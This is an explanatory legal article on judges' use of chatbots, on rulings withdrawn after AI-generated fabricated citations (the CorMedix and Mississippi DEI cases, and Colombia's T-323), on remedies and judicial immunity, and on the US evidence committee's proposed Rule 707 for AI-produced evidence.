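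Howard, the third judge, thought both colleagues had used ChatGPT well. They had published their questions, considered how much the answers were worth, and used the answers to think harder about the problem instead of delegating the decision. That description is fair here, but using ChatGPT would be harder to accept if a trial judge had privately asked the same question before finding Ross guilty.

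### Colombia's *T-323*

A well-known case of a judge consulting a chatbot comes from Colombia. Judge Juan Manuel Padilla had to decide whether to excuse an autistic boy's family from paying for his appointments, therapy and transport, which they could not afford. He ruled for the child on 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* describes the ruling as the country's first to draw on AI.

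Padilla had asked ChatGPT legal questions and copied the questions and answers into his reasons. He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from certain fees for therapy, and the answer was yes. He also asked whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably, which is legal research, and whether judges should grant claims like this one, which is very close to asking how to decide the case. In a radio interview, he said he wanted such tools to help judges write without replacing them.

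Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed Padilla's ruling in August 2024 (Corte Constitucional, 2024, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*). It found no violation of the right to due process, because Padilla had reached and justified his decision before he used ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had replaced him, the boy and the health insurer would have lost their right to have a human judge decide the case. *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* (Losano, 2026) discusses the judgment in terms of that right, known as the right to a "natural judge".

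The court set out twelve principles for using AI in the justice system. Six of them place fairly concrete demands on a judge:

| Principle | What the judge must do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | State clearly that AI was used, how far, and where its output appears, so that the parties can challenge it |
| Responsibility | Understand the tool, justify using it and answer for the result |
| Privacy | Protect personal and confidential data |
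| No substitution of human reasoning | Keep the reasoning and the decision in human hands |
| Seriousness and verification | Check the output carefully against reliable sources |
| Human control | Make sure that a person can review and correct what the tool produces |

The others are risk prevention, equality and fairness, ethical regulation, good practice and collective standards, continued monitoring, and suitability for the task. Judges may use AI for administrative work and to correct or summarise text, but not to interpret facts or evidence or to resolve cases. The court also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which runs Colombia's judiciary, to publicise the judgment. The Consejo sent it to judicial staff throughout the country in September 2024 with its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

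The transparency principle goes further than Newsom's practice of publishing his prompts because it gives the parties something to challenge. But if the parties first see the chatbot's output in the final ruling, they can challenge it only on appeal.

The finding that Padilla decided first is harder to apply to other cases. Readers cannot tell from a judgment whether the judge reached a decision before consulting the chatbot, and a judge accused of delegating has a strong incentive to say that the decision came first. Consulting a chatbot after deciding is also risky, because agreement may reassure the judge without adding any evidence, and disagreement is easy to dismiss as a hallucination. If the answer could not have changed the decision, there was little reason to include it in the judgment.

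### What current rules allow

US federal courts have worked under interim guidance on AI since July 2025. It permits judges and staff to experiment with AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. Judges and staff should verify the output independently and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Individual courts may set their own policies.

The October 2025 version of the guidance for judges in England and Wales is more specific about tasks. It says chatbots may be useful for summarising text, preparing presentations and administrative work, but advises against using them for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue but do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, so McNall disclosed more than he had to.

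The EU's AI Act regulates the software a judge uses more than it regulates the judge. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The maker of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it for human oversight. Systems for purely ancillary tasks, such as anonymising judgments, fall outside the category.

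| Rules | Use near the decision | Must the judge disclose AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| US interim guidance | Caution against delegating core functions | The judge should consider it |
| England and Wales | Legal analysis not recommended | Generally no |
| Colombia, *T-323* | No interpreting of evidence or resolving of cases | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Allowed, with duties for high-risk systems | People must be told when a high-risk system helps to decide about them |

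These rules differ in how they would treat Newsom's experiments. The US guidance left him free to ask about "landscaping", since he made the decision himself and published everything. An English judge who did the same would be using a chatbot for something close to legal analysis, which the English guidance advises against. In Colombia, whether a judge could do this might depend on whether asking for a definition counts as research or interpretation.

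The EU position is less certain, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A research product sold to courts clearly falls within the category, but a chatbot offered for general use may not, even when a judge uses it. A court that adopts such a chatbot for judicial work could, however, take on some of the maker's duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

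## What happens when a ruling itself contains AI errors?

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained fabricated content, each a day after lawyers complained. Neither judge had to pay anything, but in October 2026 an appeals court took one of the cases away from its judge.

### How false material gets into a ruling

Clerks and interns do much of the research and drafting in US courts, so they, rather than the judge, may introduce a chatbot's errors into a ruling. A judge can also take a fake citation from a party's filing, as in the UK case about the invented decision *Y (China)*.

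The risk is greater when a party drafts the ruling. US trial judges often ask the winning side for a proposed order and sign it with few changes. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised judges for adopting such drafts word for word, but held that the findings still count as the judge's own.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, decided in June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a trial court order that cited two fictitious cases. Nimat Shahid had asked to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the case. The trial judge refused in an order that the husband's lawyer appeared to have written. When Shahid raised the fictitious cases on appeal, the lawyer ignored the point and offered eleven more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court sent the matter back and imposed a $2,500 penalty over the husband's filings,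 but it did not penalise the trial judge. The judge may not have used a chatbot, but still based a ruling on cases that anyone could have found to be missing.

In October 2025 an appeals court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a criminal conviction because the judgment still contained a chatbot's message to its user, offering a reworked section "ready to copy and paste". The court objected that the judge seemed to have delegated the reasoning, the danger Colombia's Constitutional Court had warned about in *T-323*. The Esquel court did not need to find an invented precedent to annul the conviction.

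### Neals and the *CorMedix* opinion

Investors in the drug company CorMedix are suing it and its directors and officers for allegedly misleading them while seeking approval for a treatment for catheter-related infections. On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused the defendants' request to dismiss the suit.

The defendants' lawyers wrote to Neals on 22 July with a list of errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025), who later questioned Neals as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised the list. The opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited for them, and it said that other judges had refused to dismiss suits that they had in fact dismissed. It also attributed two statements to the defendants that they had allegedly never made, including one that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".

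The invented statements were arguably the worst of these errors. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit generally has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Neals's opinion gave the investors the benefit of allegations they had not made. The misreported outcomes also favoured the investors.

Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or telling anyone. He had already banned his staff from using generative AI to research or draft opinions, but only orally. An early draft then reached the docket, the court's public record of the case, before the usual reviews. He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened the reviews.

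A written ban is easier to enforce, but the intern had also broken the law school's strict policy, so another prohibition may not have helped. The ban's scope is also unclear. Neals distinguished drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools, in which he said some AI is now unavoidable. A clerk could reasonably wonder whether the ban covers a product like CoCounsel.

The opinion had stood for 23 days when the lawyers wrote, and nobody in Neals's chambers had noticed the errors. Neals described the withdrawal as swift, which is true only if measured from when the lawyers wrote.

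Neals issued a new opinion on 19 August. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he again declined to dismiss the suit. The unchanged result suggests that the errors did not determine the first ruling, though a judge may find it hard to reverse a conclusion he has already announced.

The new opinion did mention the old one, contrary to Grassley's complaint. Neals wrote in a footnote that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrew it. But the footnote did not mention false quotations or ChatGPT, so readers would not learn from it that the draft was unreliable.

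### Wingate's restraining order

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order against House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. The short-term order blocked the law before he had fully considered the challenge to it.

Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case*, lists the errors that the appeals court later found in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and two defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It attributed to the law four quoted phrases that are not in it, including "critical race theory". It stated, without evidence, that three colleges or universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It also relied on sworn declarations from four people who do not appear in the record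 and, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".

Mississippi's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day Wingate removed the order from the docket and substituted a corrected one, still dated 20 July. On 28 July the state asked him to post both versions to keep the record complete, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. He refused, and the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes his ruling that he had no duty to "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected". He relied partly on Rule 60(a) of the civil rules, which lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights, as ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports.

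Wingate (2025) gave a fuller explanation in October, after Grassley asked for one. He wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information on the docket. As in Neals's case, an early draft had reached the docket without the usual reviews. He wrote that by "clerical" he had meant that someone had failed to confirm certain information, and that the legal reasoning and the result were sound.

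"Clerical" understates these errors. Wingate's own letter contains an error that is clerical, since it twice gives the case number as one from 2021 instead of 2025, and correcting it changes nothing of substance. But a judge needs evidence to block a law, and the order cited four declarations that nobody made. Removing them could weaken the order's support, even if enough genuine evidence remained to justify it.

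Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 Fourth Circuit decision. The news site Mississippi Today reported in July 2025, in a story carried by News From The States, that it could not find the case. An unreviewed draft might explain how *Cousins* got into the first order, but not why it survived in a second order that Wingate issued to fix errors. He did not mention *Cousins* in his October letter, but he described a new procedure that should catch such a fake. A second law clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it.

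Wingate said he removed his original order because leaving it up would confuse people, and that he particularly did not want litigants without lawyers to cite it. Neals gave much the same reason. The concern is legitimate, but Wingate could have addressed it better by marking the order as withdrawn and leaving it where people could read it, much as Castel watermarked the fake *Varghese* opinion in *Mata*.

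Neither judge explained in his letter how an unfinished draft reached the docket or said whether he had read it beforehand. This is the most important gap in both letters, because a better citation checker addresses only part of the problem if a judge approves an order without reading it.

### Why the Fifth Circuit chose a new judge

In August 2025, Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until the end of the case. Mississippi appealed to the Fifth Circuit. Vance and Bose (2026) report in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* that, ten days before the hearing, the court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over.

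At the hearing on 31 August 2026, Judge Jerry Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether the errors were serious. McDuff said they were, but that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. One of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not influenced the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

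McDuff's distinction is sensible in principle, because a judge may decide a case personally and have bad reasons written up afterwards. But an appeals court has only the written reasons, and when some of those are invented, it has less basis for trusting that the judge weighed the real evidence.

On 22 October the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's court to reassign the case. In the opinion, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* quotes the court as calling the errors "extraordinarily grave". Smith also noted that the court was "lucky" to have the original order, which it could read only because Mississippi's lawyers had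 attached a copy to a later motion.

The Fifth Circuit calls reassigning a case to a new judge an extraordinary power that it rarely uses, and it applies two tests. Under the stricter test, the court considers whether the original judge would have trouble setting aside views it has found wrong, whether a new judge would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste too much work. Under the more lenient test, the court asks whether a reasonable observer might question the original judge's impartiality. Arrington reports that the panel found both tests met.

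*Jackson Federation* is not clear authority for vacating a ruling because of AI errors alone. The fabricated parties and declarations were in the restraining order, but the Fifth Circuit vacated the later injunction. Smith also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, which would be a ground for reversal even without the use of Perplexity. Robinson reports that Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph of the opinion, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case, and not the criticisms of Wingate.

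The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, though it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the law. Mississippi can enforce the law again for now, so the teachers, students and parents who sued have lost their protection, even though the false material came from the judge's office. The plaintiffs could still ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

### What each remedy can do

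The two cases show why correction by the judge is both the most useful remedy and the least dependable. It is quick and costs little, but it depends on the judge's cooperation. The other remedies in US federal courts are slower or serve a different purpose.

| Remedy | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or withdrawal | A new ruling within days or weeks | Relies on the judge, who may miss other errors |
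| Appeal | A higher court can vacate the ruling | Often not available until the case ends |
| Reassignment | A judge with no stake in the earlier ruling | Rare, and the new judge must learn the case |
| Disciplinary complaint | Censure, or a temporary stop to new cases | Does not change the ruling or pay anyone |
| Suit for damages | Compensation in theory | Judicial immunity bars nearly all such suits |

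An appeal may not correct these errors quickly. Mississippi could appeal early because federal law allows immediate appeals of preliminary injunctions, but parties usually can't appeal a refusal to dismiss a case until the case is over. If Neals had kept his first opinion, CorMedix might have had to settle, or litigate for years before a higher court looked at the false quotations.

Under a 1980 law, anyone can complain about a federal judge's conduct. The complaint goes first to the chief judge of the regional appeals court, and a council of judges can eventually censure the judge or temporarily stop assigning the judge new cases. The law does not provide for fines, and only Congress can remove the judge, by impeachment. The chief judge must separate misconduct from error, because a complaint that merely attacks the merits of a ruling is not a proper use of the process, so a complaint that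 the judge misread a precedent should fail. An allegation that the judge signed an order without reading it looks more like a complaint about conduct, though the complainant may have no way to prove it.

A suit against the judge will almost certainly fail. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), a judge had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing, and the Supreme Court held that he was immune from her claim for damages. Judges lose this immunity only for acts that are not judicial, or when they act in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Issuing an order in a pending case is a judicial act, and the judge is immune even if the order was malicious. A litigant who lost money because a judge carelessly relied on a chatbot would have a weaker claim than the plaintiff in *Stump*.

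### Arbitrators and government agencies

An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom parties agree to use instead of a court. In April 2025 John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitrator's award in favor of the video game company Valve. He alleged that the arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT, and argued that this exceeded the arbitrator's powers because the parties had agreed to a decision by a person.

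The evidence in LaPaglia's petition was circumstantial. He alleged that the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT to write an article and had wanted to finish the case before a trip. He also said that the award contained facts nobody had presented. This is the most useful evidence, because a court can compare the award with the record. The least useful is that someone at his lawyers' firm asked ChatGPT whether AI had written a paragraph of the award, and the answer was that it probably had. Schwartz made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case.

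An AI error can be harder to correct in an arbitration award than in a court judgment. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties cannot expand the short list of grounds in federal arbitration law for setting aside an award. An ordinary mistake of law is not on the list. An award might therefore stand even if the arbitrator sincerely relied on an invented precedent, although the same reliance by a trial judge would be a strong ground of appeal. The losing party has a stronger argument if it claims, as LaPaglia did, that the arbitrator left the whole decision to AI, but that is much harder to prove than a false citation.

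A US court reviewing an agency's decision must generally judge it by the reasons the agency gave, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). If a benefits office refuses a claim because of a report that a chatbot invented, its lawyers cannot defend the refusal in court by giving a better reason. An appeals court has more freedom to uphold a trial judge who reached the right result for a bad reason. AI errors should therefore be easier to challenge in an agency's decision than in a court's judgment, if the applicant learns what the agency relied on.

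### Do judges escape too lightly?

The Fifth Circuit decided both *Jackson Federation* and *Fletcher* in 2026. It fined Heather Hersh $2,500 over her brief in *Fletcher* but did not sanction Wingate, although he too had been unwilling to explain his errors. Vance and Bose write that there is "little accountability when the roles are reversed".

Grassley argues that federal judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. A court can refuse a request in a brief that relies on a false citation, but an order that relies on one already has legal effect. Abusive Discretion quotes the law professor Christina Frohock as saying that if a lawyer's filing contains such an error, "a judge can demand explanations, but it's not true in the other direction".

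The usual defence of not fining judges is that they must be able to decide cases without fearing for their income. If an unpopular ruling could lead to a fine, judges would have a reason to favour anyone who might seek one. Appeals are supposed to correct the ruling without punishing the judge. Wingate still faced consequences. After 41 years on the federal bench, he lost a prominent case in a published opinion that accused him of acting carelessly. A judge with a guaranteed salary might well mind that more than a $2,500 fine.

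This is a good argument against fining judges for their conclusions, but it doesn't cover everything that went wrong here. Confirming that cited cases exist, keeping withdrawn orders available, and telling the parties why an order was wrong have no effect on which side wins, so courts could require all three without threatening anyone's independence. Grassley has called for the judiciary to adopt formal rules on AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, and these would be a reasonable start.

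The way the explanations emerged also weakens the independence argument. Wingate told the parties in August 2025 that he owed them no further explanation, then answered many of the same questions for a senator in October. Judges who want to avoid answering to politicians about their rulings have a strong reason to answer the litigants first.

When a lawyer cites fake cases, a judge can order that lawyer to pay for the hours the opponent spent exposing them. The lawyers for CorMedix and Mississippi did the same kind of work in exposing errors in judges' orders, but immunity protects the judges from having to pay for it. A public fund could compensate parties in such cases without making any judge personally liable, much as the state already pays for the rest of the court system.

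## When is an AI system's output admissible as evidence?

A US federal court can admit an AI system's output if a qualified expert vouches for it and the judge finds the expert's method reliable. If a party offers the output without an expert, no federal rule clearly requires proof that the system works. The federal judiciary's evidence committee, a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the evidence rules, has studied this gap since 2023. It proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap, but in May 2026 it rewrote the proposal and postponed a decision, so the rule is not in force.

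### When an expert relies on AI

Experts who use AI must satisfy Rule 702 like any other expert. Suppose an appraiser values a house at $600,000 from recent sales nearby, then asks a chatbot, which estimates $610,000. If the sales data support her figure, the judge can admit her valuation and disregard the chatbot's estimate. If her figure came from the chatbot, she has to defend the chatbot's method, which she probably can't describe.

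When an expert checks her valuation against a chatbot's estimate, a close match adds little unless she can show that the chatbot's estimates are usually near actual sale prices. It adds even less if she mentioned her own figure in the prompt, because the chatbot may just repeat it. An opposing lawyer will want to see the exact prompt, and an expert who didn't keep it will have trouble defending the check.

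AI can also invent articles in an expert's bibliography. The judge must then decide whether the genuine facts and sources still support the opinion. They may, but a judge without the expert's training can't redo the analysis and has to rely on the expert's care. An expert who cites a non-existent article can't have read it, which is a reason to doubt the parts of the report that are harder to check. If AI garbled the title of a real article that the expert read, the article still supports the opinion and the error is closer to a typing mistake.

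Some systems are so complex that even a good expert can't explain how they reach a result. Judge Richard Sullivan, who served on the evidence committee until September 2026, raised this problem at an earlier meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes him saying there may be "no witness who's able to explain how the machine can learn". He added that this doesn't make the system unreliable, but the traditional *Daubert* analysis won't work on it.

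An expert can measure how often an AI system is right by running it on examples with known answers. If it makes no mistakes in 300 tests, its true error rate is probably below 1%, since a system with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But the tests have to resemble the case in court. Software that performs well on passport photographs may do much worse on dim security footage, and the developer may have changed the system since the tests.

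### The witness who pressed the button

Suppose a shop's camera films a robbery. A police technician uploads a frame to facial recognition software, which converts the face into a list of numbers and compares it with a million stored photographs. The software returns the defendant's photograph as a match, and the prosecution wants to present this result to the jury.

Rule 702 applies if the prosecution calls a computer scientist to explain the match, but it may not apply if the prosecution calls only the technician. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gave almost this example in its May report, and concluded that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" to testimony from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The prosecution might not need a witness at all, because Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate to authenticate the output of an electronic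 process.

An honest technician may still leave the jury with a false impression. Suppose the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000. A search of a million photographs should produce about ten false matches. Even if the robber's photograph is in the collection and the software finds it, only one of the about 11 people it matches is the robber. A defence lawyer could bring this out by questioning an expert, but a technician may not know the error rate or the size of the collection.

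Rule 901(b)(9) lets a proponent authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that it "produces an accurate result", but this threshold is lower than that of Rule 702, which requires the proponent to show that reliability is more likely than not. A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that the software is accurate, and that reasonable jurors could disagree, should find its output authenticated but exclude it under Rule 702.

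*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authentication with reliability. It also describes a memo in which the evidence committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, warned that repealing the rule could have unintended consequences for simpler machine evidence.

The defence could also object under Rule 701, which bars a witness who is not testifying as an expert from giving an opinion based on specialised knowledge. A claim that two faces match after a search of a million photographs looks like such an opinion. The prosecution would reply that the technician is only describing what appeared on the screen, not giving an opinion. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

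Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, told the committee that judges can already handle such cases by requiring an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. A careful judge might do so, but the defendant would then be relying on the judge's discretion, whereas Rule 702 puts a burden of proof on the prosecution.

### Should an AI statement count as hearsay?

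Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes widening the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. If the officer said instead that a neighbour had reached that conclusion, the defence would object that the testimony was hearsay and would win unless an exception applied.

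Trial lawyers make hearsay objections all the time, so they would need little training to make them against AI output. Courts also have many hearsay exceptions for admitting trustworthy statements. Bellin considers this framework "surprisingly well-suited" to AI.

Some of the hearsay exceptions don't suit AI output. Courts admit an excited remark made just after a car crash partly because the speaker had no time to invent a lie, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot. The most useful exception would probably be Rule 807, which admits hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To apply it to the face match, a judge would have to ask how the software was tested and how often it errs. An expert would face much the same questions under Rule 702.

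The evidence committee thinks the current hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, which nobody can cross-examine. If a judge excludes a neighbour's out-of-court statement, the party offering it can often call the neighbour to testify instead. Software that produced a face match can't testify, but excluding the match might persuade the prosecution to call someone who understands the software.

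Admissibility matters most in criminal cases, where the Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert can violate that right by telling the jury about an absent analyst's testimonial statements. If a laboratory replaces the analyst with software, the defendant may have no one they can insist on questioning.

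### The text published in August 2025

In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended publishing for public comment a new rule that borrows from the law on experts. It decided against amending Rule 702, which covers experts of every kind and which it had revised in 2023. The Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committee, approved publication in June over the Justice Department's opposition. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*, members of the advisory committee said they did not necessarily support the text they were advancing.

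The published rule applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had testified to it. The court could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* gives the deadline for comments as 16 February 2026.

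The idea is that a party shouldn't be able to avoid a test of reliability by offering a software's output without an expert witness. If a human examiner who compared a robber's face with a million photographs would have to defend the method, a party who uses software for the same job should have to defend the software.

### What the commenters wanted

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Of these, 3 supported the text without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers were also sceptical at the first of two public hearings, where five witnesses testified.

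Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. The same is true of emails and faxes. The rule applied only to evidence that would have needed an expert if it came from a person, which should have excluded most of these items, but lawyers could still have argued about which ones it covered. The exemption for simple scientific instruments was meant to narrow the rule, but commenters criticised it as vague.

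The foundation also argued, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the rule would probably backfire by encouraging unreliable evidence. Other commenters worried that it would let parties get AI output admitted without an expert. A lawyer who now hires an expert to be safe might read Rule 707 as permission to avoid the expense. This objection is weaker if judges would apply the four requirements strictly, because a party without an expert would then struggle to meet them.

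Commenters disagreed most about whether courts need a rule yet. The Justice Department said courts had not yet faced the anticipated problem of AI evidence offered without an expert. The American Bar Association considered the rule redundant because existing rules cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that federal defenders were seeing it and gave the example of Cellebrite, which police use to extract data from phones. An exact copy of a phone's contents may not require an expert, but an AI tool that then searches those contents for patterns or infers who is connected to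 whom is doing an analyst's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said that a judge today could admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

Prosecutors and defenders both have an interest in the answer, because prosecutors would often offer this evidence and defenders would resist it. The small number of rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare, and does little to undermine the defenders' account. Most federal criminal cases end in guilty pleas, so a face match can lead to a conviction without a judge deciding whether it was admissible. Even at trial, a defence lawyer who sees no clear rule to invoke may not object.

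Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should have to establish an AI system's reliability in every case. Some thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that future AI might be able to demonstrate its own reliability. Requiring an expert every time would give the opposing party someone to question, but it would be expensive and could exclude output from a system that independent testers had already shown to be accurate.

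Some also wanted Rule 707 to have its own standards. Written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published for its January hearing included a complaint that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to fit machines and algorithms. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, objected that the same AI output would then face one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did. His objection is a good one, because a party could choose the easier route.

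### The May 2026 redraft

The committee's redraft deals with several of these complaints:

| Question | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Machine-generated evidence, except from simple scientific instruments | Products of artificial intelligence, except facts open to judicial notice |
| What must the proponent show? | The four requirements of Rule 702, by cross-reference | Essentially the same four, written out |
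| Is an expert needed? | The text did not say | Ordinarily yes, to establish reliability |
| Must the proponent warn the other side? | Only the explanatory note discussed it | Yes, with reasonable notice |

The redraft appears to cover the face match. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", and a report that two photographs probably show the same person is a prediction. The match would also need an expert if a person had made it, because it involves picking out a stranger from a million photographs. A prosecutor might argue that ordinary witnesses recognise faces all the time, but those are the faces of people they know.

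The prosecution would then have to establish four things:

| Requirement | What it means for the face match |
|---|---|
| The evidence will help the jury | The match must add something to what jurors can see by comparing the footage with the defendant |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | The frame must be clear enough, and the software's training data must represent people like the defendant |
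| It comes from reliable principles and methods | Tests on similar footage, preferably by people independent of the developer, must show a low error rate |
| The method was reliably applied to this case | The technician must have used suitable settings, and the records should let someone else repeat the search |

The technician can help with the last requirement by describing the upload and the settings, but cannot explain the software's training or error rate. The redraft therefore ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the match. Roth took the word "providing" in the text to mean that the expert need not always testify in person. In current *Daubert* hearings, parties sometimes submit an expert's conclusions in an affidavit.

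In "exceptional circumstances", the judge could rely on other proof. The committee's draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate. Suppose an independent laboratory had tested this version of the software on thousands of dim security images and published its results. The prosecution could argue that the study shows more than an expert could add. A brochure from the software company should not be enough, because the note gives weight to outside evaluation and to whether the opponent can access the system.

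The note also warns against "function creep", which means using a process for purposes its makers did not intend. Police may use facial recognition to generate leads, where a false match wastes a little time if officers follow it up properly. Proving identity to a jury requires much greater accuracy, so tests that justify using a system for leads may not justify using it as evidence.

The prosecution would have to give the defence reasonable notice, so that the defence could find its own expert before trial. The prosecution could not avoid the rule through judicial notice, by which a court accepts a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute, because the identity of a robber is far less certain than a distance from Google Maps. Courts already take judicial notice of such distances, and Capra gave this as an example of what the exception would protect.

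The police officer who asked ChatGPT who committed the crime would fail much earlier. The officer would need evidence that ChatGPT can identify criminals from a description of a case and that it did so reliably here, and it's hard to see what study could supply that evidence.

The definition of artificial intelligence may cause more trouble than the four requirements. It comes from a statute Congress passed in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and was not written to classify evidence. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot's summary of a thousand emails falls outside the definition because it isn't a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The better reading is probably that choosing what to include is a decision, but the wording leaves this unclear. Shapiro also pointed out that the Justice Department uses a different definition, and that many tools used in court may combine AI with other technology.

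### An expert for the judge but not for the jury

The committee considered three versions of the redraft, which differ in when the proponent must supply an expert. Version One always requires an expert to persuade the judge that the evidence is reliable. Version Two, which members preferred, ordinarily requires one but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. Version Three requires an expert at trial as well, where the opponent can cross-examine the expert.

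Under Version Two, the prosecution could use an expert to satisfy the judge before trial and then call only the technician in front of the jury. The defence could still present its own expert, point to studies of the software's mistakes or show that the software had given inconsistent answers. The committee's note concedes that the inability to cross-examine remains a concern. It suggests that the judge consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

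Such an instruction seems a weak substitute for cross-examination. Jurors learn from it that machines can be wrong, but not how to judge whether this one was. In the robbery case, jurors need to know that about ten innocent people would also have matched, but a defendant who can't afford an expert may have nobody to explain this to the jury.

Version Three would solve this problem, but Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, explained that it would effectively turn Rule 707 into Rule 702. A simpler rule requiring a party who offers AI conclusions to call an expert might then be enough. The committee's choice makes more sense if validation becomes good enough that a live expert adds little. Validation probably isn't that good for many current systems, and the note says that the reliability standards will "ordinarily be impossible to meet" unless the party presents an expert.

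The note is more flexible about systems that nobody can explain. It says that in most cases the court should find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable, but the proponent can overcome this if an expert describes how developers trained the system and validation studies establish a low error rate. This answers Sullivan's worry because courts can use a system that works even if nobody can trace how it reached a particular result.

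### Why the committee held the rule back

On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to continue discussing Rule 707 in the fall. The changes to the rule were large enough that the committee would have had to publish it again, and members first wanted advice on how to define AI and how parties could prove that its conclusions are reliable. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, also favoured more study. Members decided to consider Rule 707 together with draft Rule 901(c), which concerns deepfakes.

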